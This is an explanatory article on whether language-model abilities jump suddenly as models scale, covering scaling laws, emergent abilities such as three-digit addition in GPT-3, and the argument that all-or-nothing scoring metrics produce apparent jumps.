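# Do AI capabilities jump as models scale? The evidence, and the Magikarp-to-Gyarados analogy

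## What does it mean for a capability to jump as models scale?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Since about 2018, developers have made these models larger and trained them on more text, and the models have gained abilities in arithmetic, translation, programming and many other tasks. Average prediction error falls smoothly as models grow, but on some tests, models of several sizes in a row scored no better than chance and a somewhat larger one did well. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps reflect a sudden change in the models, and whether anyone could predict them.

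A popular analogy comes from the Pokémon games, where Magikarp, a fish that is almost useless in battle, turns into the powerful Gyarados when it reaches a set level. The analogy shows what a jump would look like, but it is not evidence that AI systems behave that way.

### Training, scale and loss

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start random. In training, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the true next token more probable, and the process repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. Programmers choose the procedure and the text, but they don't write in facts or rules of grammar, as an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown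 University, points out. They therefore find out what a model can do only by testing it after training.

Scale means the size of a training run. Researchers measure it in parameters, training tokens or training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates compute at six operations per parameter per token, roughly two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the six-operation rule, training it took about 6 × 10^23 operations.

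The loss is the average error of the model's predictions, measured in nats. For a single token, it equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is therefore close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Downstream tasks are the other things people test a model on, such as adding numbers or answering exam questions.

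Kaplan and colleagues trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss followed a power law in compute:

L(C) = a·C^(−b)

They measured C in petaflop-days of 8.64 × 10^19 operations each. In those units, their fit gives a ≈ 2.66 and b = 0.050. One petaflop-day of efficient training should then bring the loss to 2.66 nats, and ten should bring it to 2.66 × 10^(−0.05), or 2.37, a fall of 11 percent. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 7 percent to a little over 9 percent. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that halving the loss therefore takes twenty doublings of compute, a factor of about a million.

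Later work has changed the formula without disturbing the smoothness. Text contains some real unpredictability that no model can remove, so the loss has to level off somewhere above zero, as Kaplan and colleagues recognised. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted more than 400 training runs with a formula that includes this floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had advised training a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should instead grow by the same factor, a little over three.

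The smoothness depends on which models are included and how well they are tuned. The original compute curve has a visible lump where the best network goes from one layer to two, and Kaplan and colleagues left the one-layer networks out of their fit. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) showed in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the result also depends on how thoroughly researchers search for good hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that they choose before a run. When the team tried only 4 combinations of settings at each scale, their small models showed no scaling law. When they tried 256, an accurate one appeared. The law describes the best result attainable at each scale, so a kink in a plot of a few models may just reflect poor tuning.

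### Why a smooth loss does not fix the shape of a score

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one skill affects a tiny part of it. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to an addition problem, and that one model gives those tokens a probability of 1 percent while a slightly larger model gives them 99 percent. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 nats to 0.01, but the average over all text falls by less than 0.000005 nats, too little to notice on a chart. Kaplan and colleagues anticipated something like this when they compared the loss to the growth of an economy, which rises smoothly and doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

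*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how the smooth loss curve could consist entirely of small jumps. It assumes that a network learns separate skills, each either present or absent, in order of how often they are needed to predict the training text, and that the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)). After the network has learned n skills, the remaining avoidable loss is the total reduction that the unlearned skills would bring, which shrinks roughly as n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the network, so this loss follows a power law in size even though each skill is learned all at once.

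They then built a case where this happens by training small networks on 500 versions of a puzzle. Each version asks whether three particular digits out of a hundred contain an odd or even number of ones, and some versions came up far more often than others. On each version, networks below a rough threshold of size or data failed and networks above it succeeded, while the average loss fell along a power law. The pattern was less clear in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. So the mechanism is possible, but the evidence that it is the main one in language models is tentative.

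The rule for scoring answers also affects how loss translates into a score. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) cites work in which accuracy, which gives no credit for a near miss, stays at the level of guessing until the loss falls to a certain point. The 2026 study by Lourie and colleagues relies on a related finding that models trained on the same data that reach the same loss tend to have the same capabilities, even when their sizes differ. If that is right, the score on a task is a function of the loss, but that function could be a straight line or could stay flat over a long range and then change sharply.

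*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) sorted 46 tasks from an earlier project by how the score changed as the loss fell. Only 18 of them, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others the score got worse, rose and fell, was too noisy to read, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose suddenly. The 39 percent might not hold in other setups, because one set of common-sense questions gave an erratic curve in that project and a clean one in another, where details such as the number of answer choices differed.

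### Model scale, training steps and calendar time

Plots of AI progress put different things along the bottom, and arguments about jumps often slide from one to another.

When the axis is scale, each point is a separate model at the end of its training. The points are few and far apart. Google's PaLM models, for example, had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The shape of the graph also depends on how scale is measured. Chinchilla used the same training compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and over four times the training text. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Hoffmann and colleagues report 60.0 percent for Gopher and 67.6 for Chinchilla. The score therefore falls as the number of parameters grows, but if scale means compute, Chinchilla scores 7.6 points higher at the same scale.

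When the axis is training steps, each point is a snapshot of one network during a single run. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes how OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, became much better at telling favourable sentences from unfavourable ones at one point in its training. The post also discusses grokking, in which a network's accuracy on unseen examples rises sharply long after it has fitted its training examples. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) collects further cases, including one in which researchers measured the loss separately for different groups of examples and found breakthroughs that were not visible in the average.

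A jump during training may not show up when finished models are compared. If every network in a family acquires a skill abruptly halfway through its training run, all the finished models have the skill, and a plot of it against scale is flat. Conversely, a large network might acquire a skill gradually over its whole run while a smaller one never starts to learn it. Their final scores would then be far apart, though neither run contained a jump.

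When capability is plotted against calendar time, each point is a product whose date depends on when a company chose to release it. By Forethought's figures, GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3, so a user who moved from one to the next skipped everything in between. Releases also differ in more than size. Forethought quotes estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training compute grew about fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year. Progress can therefore look fast per year but slow per unit of compute. Beren, a machine-learning practitioner who writes a technical blog, adds that the industry has successively used "scaling" to mean more parameters, more and better data, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and longer computation when answering.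 He says clear scaling laws exist only for the loss on a fixed kind of training text. A jump between two products may come more from a change in data than from an increase in scale.

### Steep, broken or unpredicted

A jump is a steep rise in a measured score over a small increase in scale, training or time. People who report one often mean more than that. They may mean that the curve has a break, so the score goes from low to high with no values in between, however finely one samples. Or they may mean that the rise surprised people who had seen only the earlier part of the curve.

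The best-known definition comes from a 2022 paper that calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. This definition doesn't mention speed or surprise, though CSET notes that the paper's argument depends on both. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), the main reply to the paper, treats sharpness and unpredictability as separate properties. Either can occur without the other. In an example from Windows on Theory, an athlete trains to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily, while the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to almost certain within a short period. A coach who measured the height every week could predict that steep rise quite well. MMLU scores, on the other hand, surprised forecasters without a sudden jump. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, Gopher 60.0 and Chinchilla 67.6. Hoffmann and colleagues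 published Chinchilla's score in 2022, and it already exceeded the 63.4 percent that a group of 73 forecasters had expected for June 2023.

The claim that the curve has a break is the hardest of these to test, because nobody trains a model at every size. Critics have also argued that a break is implausible, because a model with 1,000,001 parameters would hardly succeed where one with 1,000,000 fails. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, accepts that the curve might look smooth at a fine enough resolution, but replies that the smaller models' scores are flat, so nobody extrapolating from them would expect the rise. This is a reasonable reply, but Wei is no longer defending a break, only arguing that the rise couldn't be predicted from the smaller models. Forecasters often use "discontinuity" in this weaker sense, to mean a jump far larger than they would have expected from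 the earlier trend, and a continuous curve can contain one.

The logistic curve, an S-shape common in statistics, makes this concrete. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and let the score on some imaginary task be

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(x − 24)))

| Training compute (operations) | Score |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.03% |
| 10^23 | 2% |
| 3.2 × 10^23 | 12% |
| 10^24 | 50% |
| 3.2 × 10^24 | 88% |
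| 10^25 | 98% |

The function is continuous but steep. For any score between 0 and 100 percent, some amount of compute produces it. But two models 70 times apart in compute, like GPT-3 and GPT-4, would score about 2 and 98 percent if they fell on either side of the midpoint, and a chart with only those two points would look like a transformation.

How steep the curve looks depends on the axis. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, it is an S that rises mostly within a hundredfold range. On a linear axis from zero to 2 × 10^24 operations, the same curve rises fairly gently, passing 23 percent a quarter of the way along and 50 percent at the middle, and reaching 77 percent at the end. If the linear axis extends to 10^26, the rise looks nearly vertical at the left edge. Some critics have suggested that reported jumps are products of the logarithmic axis. Wei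 answers that one of his examples still shows a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters when replotted on a linear axis, and that a logarithmic axis suits a field whose models grow by multiples. This dispute is about steepness, not continuity, because switching between these axes can neither create nor remove a break in the curve.

Prediction is a separate difficulty, even in this example, where the formula is simple and known. Suppose a forecaster tests three models, trained with 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 operations, on 100 questions. On average, the models would answer about 0, 0 and 2 questions correctly. Many curves fit those results, including some that level off at 2 percent.

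## Which abilities seemed to appear suddenly in larger models?

The first well-known case was arithmetic. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight OpenAI models of similar design, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. The models had learned only to predict text, and the team tested whether they could also do arithmetic. One test had 2,000 three-digit addition problems, made from random pairs of numbers below 1,000. Before each problem, the prompt (the text a model reads before it answers) contained 50 solved examples. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

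The table shows the results, along with scores for two-digit addition and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The prompts for those two tests also contained solved examples.

| Parameters | TriviaQA | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0% | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 16.3% | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 26.5% | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1% | 4.5% | 0.55% |
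| 2.7 billion | 42.3% | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6% | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 57.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 71.2% | 100% | 80.4% |

On three-digit sums, the six smallest models got fewer than 1 in 100 right, the 13-billion-parameter model about 1 in 12, and GPT-3 about 4 in 5. With 2,000 problems, a difference that large can't be luck. Memorisation is also unlikely, because Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the problems in two common written forms and found only 17. GPT-3's mistakes included failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was calculating the answers rather than recalling them.

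The same models got better at trivia at every step, so the jump was specific to addition. The size at which models learned to add also depended on the number of digits. Scores on two-digit sums rose at smaller sizes, and GPT-3 still solved only about a quarter of four-digit problems and a tenth of five-digit ones.

The last step in the table is also much larger than the others. Each of the smaller models is between 1.7 and 2.8 times the size of the one before it, but GPT-3 is more than 13 times the size of its nearest neighbour. If the team had kept doubling, they would have trained three more models in between, and nobody knows how those would have scored. The odds of a correct answer (right answers per wrong one) rose about tenfold in the single doubling from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, then about 45-fold over the nearly four doublings to GPT-3. By that measure, the models improved faster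 per doubling just before the apparent leap than during it.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that the loss on the correct answers to arithmetic problems fell smoothly as models in the GPT-3 family got larger. It also describes "phases of learning". When asked to name the first and second presidents of the United States, the smallest models assigned almost no probability to the correct names. Somewhat larger models favoured George Washington for both, and only even larger models distinguished between the two questions.

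### From arithmetic to a general pattern

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that arithmetic was an example of a wider pattern. Developers could predict a model's loss on a broad range of text, but not when it would become able to do a particular task. The paper compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than single days.

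They gave two other examples. On MMLU, the set of exam-like questions, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, where guessing would score 25. The full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of programs that solved the given problem rose from 6 percent at 68 billion parameters to 13 percent at 138 billion, after hardly changing over the previous hundredfold increase in size. The programming example is the weakest of the three, because the score and the model's size both roughly doubled, and 87 percent of the larger model's programs still failed.

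Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic were concerned about safety. If an ability can be missing from every small model but present in a large one, the same could be true of a harmful ability, and people testing the small models would have no warning of it.

BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, was a far larger set of tests. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers compiled its 204 tasks and tried them on models of many sizes. Scores on most tasks improved smoothly with size, but on others they stayed near zero for a while and then jumped, which the researchers called "breakthrough" behaviour.

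### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the pattern its lasting name and defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Jason Wei, the lead author, later answered the critics. The definition draws on the idea that changes in quantity can bring about changes in kind, which the physicist Philip Anderson popularised in his 1972 essay "More Is Different".

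The team surveyed existing results and trained no new models. Most of their examples came from six families: GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and a set of models from Anthropic. A task qualified if models scored about as well as chance up to some scale and well above chance at larger scales. They set no numerical cut-off for either condition.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes the example of a BIG-bench arithmetic task that mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models rose above chance at about 2 × 10^22 training operations, and LaMDA models at about 10^23. On MMLU, the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with roughly 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

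A third example is Word in Context, where the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gets half the answers right. With one solved example in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. The largest PaLM model later beat chance without that change, after 2.5 × 10^24 training operations. This is good evidence that even the people who build a model can draw the wrong conclusion from a flat curve.

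However, a model can perform above chance and still fail most of the time. Wei and colleagues say that three-digit addition emerged in the GPT-3 family at the 13-billion-parameter model, which got only one in 12 sums right. Brown and colleagues had instead highlighted the jump between that model and the full GPT-3. The model size at which addition appears therefore depends on whether the ability means getting some sums right or most of them.

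### How few models each curve contains

For each ability, Wei and colleagues list the compute of the smallest model that beat chance. Unless scores went up and down with size, the point where the model family starts to beat chance lies between that model and the next smaller one. The table uses the compute figures from their appendix to show how wide this interval is.

| Task and model family | Largest model near chance | Smallest model above chance | Ratio of compute |
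|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition, GPT-3 | 6.7 billion parameters, 1.2 × 10^22 operations | 13 billion, 2.3 × 10^22 | 1.9 |
| BIG-bench arithmetic, LaMDA | 29 billion, 2.3 × 10^22 | 69 billion, 1.2 × 10^23 | 5 |
| Word in Context, PaLM | 62 billion, 2.9 × 10^23 | 540 billion, 2.5 × 10^24 | 9 |
| MMLU, Gopher | 7.1 billion, 1.3 × 10^22 | 280 billion, 5.5 × 10^23 | 43 |
| MMLU, Chinchilla | 7.1 billion, 8.5 × 10^21 | 70 billion, 5.6 × 10^23 | 66 |

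The shape of the arithmetic curves is fairly well known, since GPT-3 came in eight sizes and LaMDA in thirteen. The shape of the MMLU curves is less certain because Gopher and Chinchilla each came in only four sizes, and each curve has three points at the bottom and one far above them. Chinchilla's score could have climbed steadily from 25 percent to 67.6 over the 66-fold gap in compute, at about 7 points per doubling, which few people would call a jump. Still, in both families, the scores of the three smaller models gave no indication of what the largest would score.

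### How common the jumps were

Examples picked because they jump can't show how often jumps happen. BIG-bench is more informative here, because its contributors didn't choose the tasks for the shape of their curves. Two members of Wei and colleagues' team went through 210 BIG-bench tasks and sorted them by hand. They acknowledged that "near-random" is a matter of judgement, and labelled a task emergent only when both were confident about it. Their lists contain:

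| How scores changed with scale | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 |
| Stayed near chance, then rose well above it | 67 |
| Stayed near chance for every model | 45 |
| Other (noisy, unrelated to scale, falling, or too little data) | 40 |

By this count, jumps were slightly more common than smooth improvement, which doesn't fit well with Quanta Magazine's report that improvement was smooth on most tasks. The count probably overstates the number of jumps. In 42 of the 67 cases, every earlier model had stayed near chance and a PaLM model was the first to beat it. PaLM came in only three sizes and differed from its predecessors in more than scale, including its training data. On 14 of those tasks, the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA did not, even though both were bigger and had used more compute, so something other than size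 must have contributed to those gains.

The authors also found that the proportion of tasks that jumped varied by subject. It was highest in analogical reasoning, working out which sense of a word applies, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. It was low in arithmetic and mathematics, which surprised the authors because arithmetic had provided some of the earliest examples. Five versions of a task called "simple arithmetic" improved smoothly, "modified arithmetic" jumped, and "multistep arithmetic" stayed at chance. This would make sense if models of the period could solve the easy problems at most sizes, the moderately hard ones only at the largest sizes, and the hardest ones at no size.

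Tasks that stayed at chance were most common in visual reasoning (8 of 13), which is unsurprising for models trained on text. Wei and colleagues found no clear trend across categories, and most categories contained fewer than twenty tasks, so a different selection of tasks could easily change the rankings. On MMLU, which sorts its questions by subject, scores unexpectedly rose most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science and mathematics between the second-largest and largest Gopher and Chinchilla models.

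### Prompting methods that helped only larger models

Wei and colleagues also counted a technique as emergent if it had no effect, or did harm, until models reached a certain size. The best-known case is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its steps before its final answer. When LaMDA models were tested on math word problems, it beat ordinary prompting only once training compute reached about 10^23 operations. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), a summary by two of the paper's authors, puts that point at 10^22 and adds that smaller models did worse with the method than without it. Only one LaMDA model lies between the two figures, so the difference may be due to how the chart was read.

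Other techniques began to help at very different model sizes. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks but improved models with about 70 billion. Another team soon got a similar benefit with an 11-billion-parameter model that had a different architecture. Training models to write out their working in a "scratchpad" began to help with eight-digit addition at only 40 million parameters, although GPT-3, which is more than 4,000 times larger, struggled with five-digit addition when it answered directly.

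None of this requires a jump in the models. If scores with and without a technique both rise smoothly but at different rates, one will overtake the other at some model size. A researcher who tries the technique only on small models will still wrongly conclude that it is useless.

### Learning a skill or learning from examples

Nearly all the tests behind these claims put solved examples in the prompt. One objection is that larger models may have improved mainly at in-context learning, which is the ability to work out from those examples what the task is and how to do it. If so, one general ability would explain many apparently separate jumps, and there would be less reason to expect unrelated skills to appear without warning.

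Brown and colleagues also tested their models with only an instruction and no examples, which allows a partial check. In that test, the 13-billion-parameter model got 1.4 percent of three-digit addition problems right, and GPT-3 got 34.2 percent. Examples more than doubled GPT-3's score, but even without them it did far better than any smaller model did with them. In-context learning therefore can't be the whole explanation for this jump.

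Learning from examples in the prompt mattered much more on one of the word puzzles, where it accounted for most of GPT-3's success. Models had to recover a word that had a random symbol or space between each pair of adjacent letters. GPT-3 solved 8 percent of these puzzles with no examples and 67 percent with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model solved 27 percent with 100 examples.

More examples could also lower accuracy. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model got 73 percent right after one example and 56 percent after 50, so its few-shot score understated how well it could add. A curve drawn from one-example prompts would rise earlier and show a much smaller final step to GPT-3.

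Even if in-context learning accounted for most of the jumps, the larger models could still do things with a given prompt that the smaller ones couldn't. Brown and colleagues found that the benefit of examples often grew with model size, so the ability to learn from a prompt would also have come with scale. The objection leaves open whether small models could reach the same scores by other means. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that three openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 98.5 and 100 percent on simple addition. A GPT-3 model of about that size had got under 1 percent of three-digit sums right.

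## How much of a jump comes from the way answers are scored?

On the arithmetic tests that Brown and colleagues gave the GPT-3 models, an answer with one wrong digit earned no credit. Three Stanford University researchers, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this kind of scoring produces many of the reported jumps. In their account, models make steadily fewer mistakes as they get larger, and the sudden rise comes from the metric, the rule that turns answers into a score.

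The Stanford team agrees that larger models can do things smaller ones can't, as Quanta Magazine points out, but questions whether the change was sudden and unpredictable. The BIG-bench researchers had already seen some jumps vanish when they gave partial credit, as Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) recount in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. The Stanford team turned that observation into specific predictions and tested them.

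### Answers with several parts

Suppose an answer has L pieces, such as digits or tokens (L stands for length here, not loss), and a model gets each piece right with probability p. Suppose also that the pieces are independent, so getting one right makes the others no more or less likely to be right. The chance of getting the first two right is then p × p, the chance of getting the first three right is p × p × p, and the chance of getting the whole answer right is

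exact match = p^L

The average number of wrong pieces is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer with ten pieces, the two measures give:

| Chance of getting each piece right | Exact match | Average number of wrong pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two mistakes per answer and adds 3 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 also removes two mistakes but adds 32 points.

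Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo assume that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters. Since p equals e^(−loss), exact match equals e^(−L × loss), which rises smoothly with scale but more steeply for longer answers. The power law is only an illustration, and another smooth decline would also work. But the argument requires the loss on the task itself to fall smoothly, which the scaling laws for average text don't guarantee. If the loss on sums fell only as fast as the average loss in Kaplan and colleagues' fit, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 would take about 2 × 10^16 times as much compute. On tasks where models improved quickly, the loss must have fallen far faster than average.

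The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the independence assumption is false. A model that misreads a problem will probably get several digits wrong together, and a missed carry can make the next digit wrong too. When mistakes cluster in the same answers, the exact-match score is higher than p^L. In the extreme case, a model gets every digit right in half its answers and every digit wrong in the other half. Its p is 0.5, but its exact-match score is 50 percent instead of 0.1 percent, and the score would rise in step with p. How much exact match steepens a curve therefore depends on how the mistakes are spread across answers.

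The published GPT-3 scores allow a rough check. If each three-digit addition problem has a three-digit answer and the digits are independent, the cube root of the score gives the accuracy per digit. This is about 11 percent for the smallest model, 21 percent at 6.7 billion parameters, 44 percent at 13 billion and 93 percent at 175 billion. (About half the answers have four digits, but the fourth root gives a curve of much the same shape.) Even on this measure, accuracy rose more between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, roughly a doubling, than over the fiftyfold increase before it. Exact-match scoring made the jump look larger, but it doesn't seem to have created all of it. The calculation could be misleading, though, because it assumes that all digits are equally hard. A small model that always got the first digit right and guessed the other two would average 40 percent per digit, but the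 cube root would give about 22 percent.

### Thresholds and the hurdle

Many of the reported jumps were on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where the model picks one option, so the p^L formula doesn't apply. The usual metric gives full marks if the right option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 49 to 51 percent goes from zero to full marks. The Brier score instead adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. Lower is better, and in this example the score would fall only from 0.52 to 0.48.

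Boaz Barak's example on Windows on Theory, of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle, works the same way. The improvement looks more sudden the more consistent the athlete is. Suppose the athlete's jumps vary around their average height with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The athlete then clears the hurdle 2 percent of the time with an average of 90 centimetres, 50 percent with an average of 100, and 98 percent with an average of 110. If the standard deviation is 20 centimetres, the same improvement from 90 to 110 raises the success rate only from 31 to 69 percent.

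*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a general rule that the score is the probability that some underlying quantity exceeds a threshold, and that this probability can change sharply even when the quantity changes smoothly. When a benchmark's questions vary widely in difficulty, models cross the threshold on different questions at different sizes, so the average score rises gradually. The average jumps only if models cross the threshold on many questions at about the same size.

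All-or-nothing scoring doesn't always produce jumps. Berti and colleagues describe a re-analysis of two public leaderboards, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, including MMLU. But this is weak evidence against jumps within a single model family, because combining families that jump at different sizes would also give a gradual curve.

### Small test sets

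A model with a true accuracy of 0.1 percent has about a 90 percent chance (0.999^100) of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. The test would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95 percent chance of showing even one correct answer.

Exact-match scoring can hide real progress. If answers have ten pieces, a model that gets 30 percent of pieces right will get the whole answer right about 0.0006 percent of the time, and a model that gets 50 percent right will do so about 0.1 percent of the time. Both will usually score zero on 100 questions, so a chart would show no improvement even though the average number of mistakes per answer has fallen from seven to five. Using more questions, or sampling many answers to each one, can reveal these low success rates.

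Small test sets can't explain the jump in three-digit addition, though. Brown and colleagues used 2,000 problems, and even their smallest model got three of them right.

### Rescoring the GPT-3 models' answers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first tested the four GPT-3 models OpenAI then offered to outside users, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, scores jumped when the correct answer had four or five digits.

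The team then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens you would have to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer. By this measure, the models improved steadily with size. The team also generated more test problems and found that every model did better than chance under exact match, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer. The p^L formula predicts both results.

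Rescoring the same answers is a good design because any difference between the curves must come from the metric. But each curve has only four points, with a 26-fold gap in size between the last two, and the 13-billion-parameter model that improved so much in Brown and colleagues' test is missing. Having so few models can make an improvement look either smoother or more sudden than it is.

Berti and colleagues also argue that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 is only one edit away from the correct 9724 but is off by 7,000. This criticism is fair, but it matters less for the paper's argument, which needs only a measure that changes in proportion to the number of mistakes. They criticize the plot of the larger test set for using a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 look gentle.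 However, the formula predicts that steep rise, and the logarithmic axis lets readers see whether the small models' scores also fit the formula. Their more serious objection is that the paper calls the match between formula and data "qualitative" and doesn't test it statistically.

### The survey of BIG-bench metrics

Most of the other models with reported jumps were private, so the team turned to published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that if metrics cause the jumps, the jumps should be concentrated under a few metrics. To look for jumps, they used an "emergence score", which divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model to the next. At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. In a separate list of jumps that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92 percent appeared under two metrics, exact match and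 the standard multiple-choice grade.

The 92 percent figure is hard to interpret on its own. If those two metrics scored most of the tasks, most of the jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. The team's best answer is that BIG-bench often scores the same task by several metrics, so the absence of jumps under the others is evidence that the choice of metric matters.

The emergence score can also miss large jumps that follow slow improvement. Berti and colleagues point out that four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent get only 8.5, far below the 100 that they say the paper required. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 90 percent would give 899, even though the final leap is only about 20 points larger. Most of the difference in emergence score comes from how flat the curve was beforehand.

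A more direct check used Google's LaMDA models, whose BIG-bench answers were public. The team took tasks on which LaMDA jumped under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks, so the check shows that the effect occurs in real language models, but not how common it is.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also warn that some curves will look like jumps by luck, because there are so many of them. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. Those figures multiply to 88,000 combinations, though they put the total at about a million. Luck is a more plausible explanation for an isolated result on a small task than for three-digit addition.

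### Producing jumps on purpose

Finally, the team tried to create jumps in image models, where they knew of no reported jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. They then invented a metric that counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a fixed cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the ability to reconstruct photographs seemed to appear suddenly.

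Two kinds of network that classify handwritten characters showed similar results. Accuracy on single images rose smoothly, but the score jumped when a network had to classify several images correctly to earn any credit.

These experiments show that a metric can create a jump without any unusual change in the models, but they don't show whether the jumps in language models had the same cause. The May 2023 preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* concluded from the GPT-3 test that the researcher's choice of metric was the source of emergent abilities. In the final version, the same passage says that this choice can explain the observations, although a figure caption still says that metrics "created" the abilities. The final version also says that language models may have real emergent abilities and that only some earlier claims appear to be mirages.

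### Do any jumps survive finer scoring?

Wei gives several examples of jumps that remain when answers can earn partial credit. But some of the metrics used in such examples can still change abruptly. BLEU scores translations by counting short word sequences they share with a reference. It can give zero to a three-word sentence that matches its reference perfectly, because the sentence contains no four-word sequences. In simulations by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, small changes in the error rate per token caused large changes in BLEU, so a jump in BLEU doesn't rule out their explanation.

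All-or-nothing scoring can't explain one of Wei's examples, a task that involved rewriting text in the International Phonetic Alphabet. The loss itself had a large kink. Loss has no threshold and doesn't require the whole answer to be right. According to Berti and colleagues, models that learned facts from invented biographies mixed into ordinary web text also showed a sharp transition as size increased, even when the researchers measured it by loss.

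Wei also points to tasks on which scores fell over several model sizes and then rose sharply. If p only rises, p^L can't fall, so exact match doesn't explain this pattern. But on a multiple-choice test, the score can fall while the probability of the right option rises, if the probability of a wrong option rises faster.

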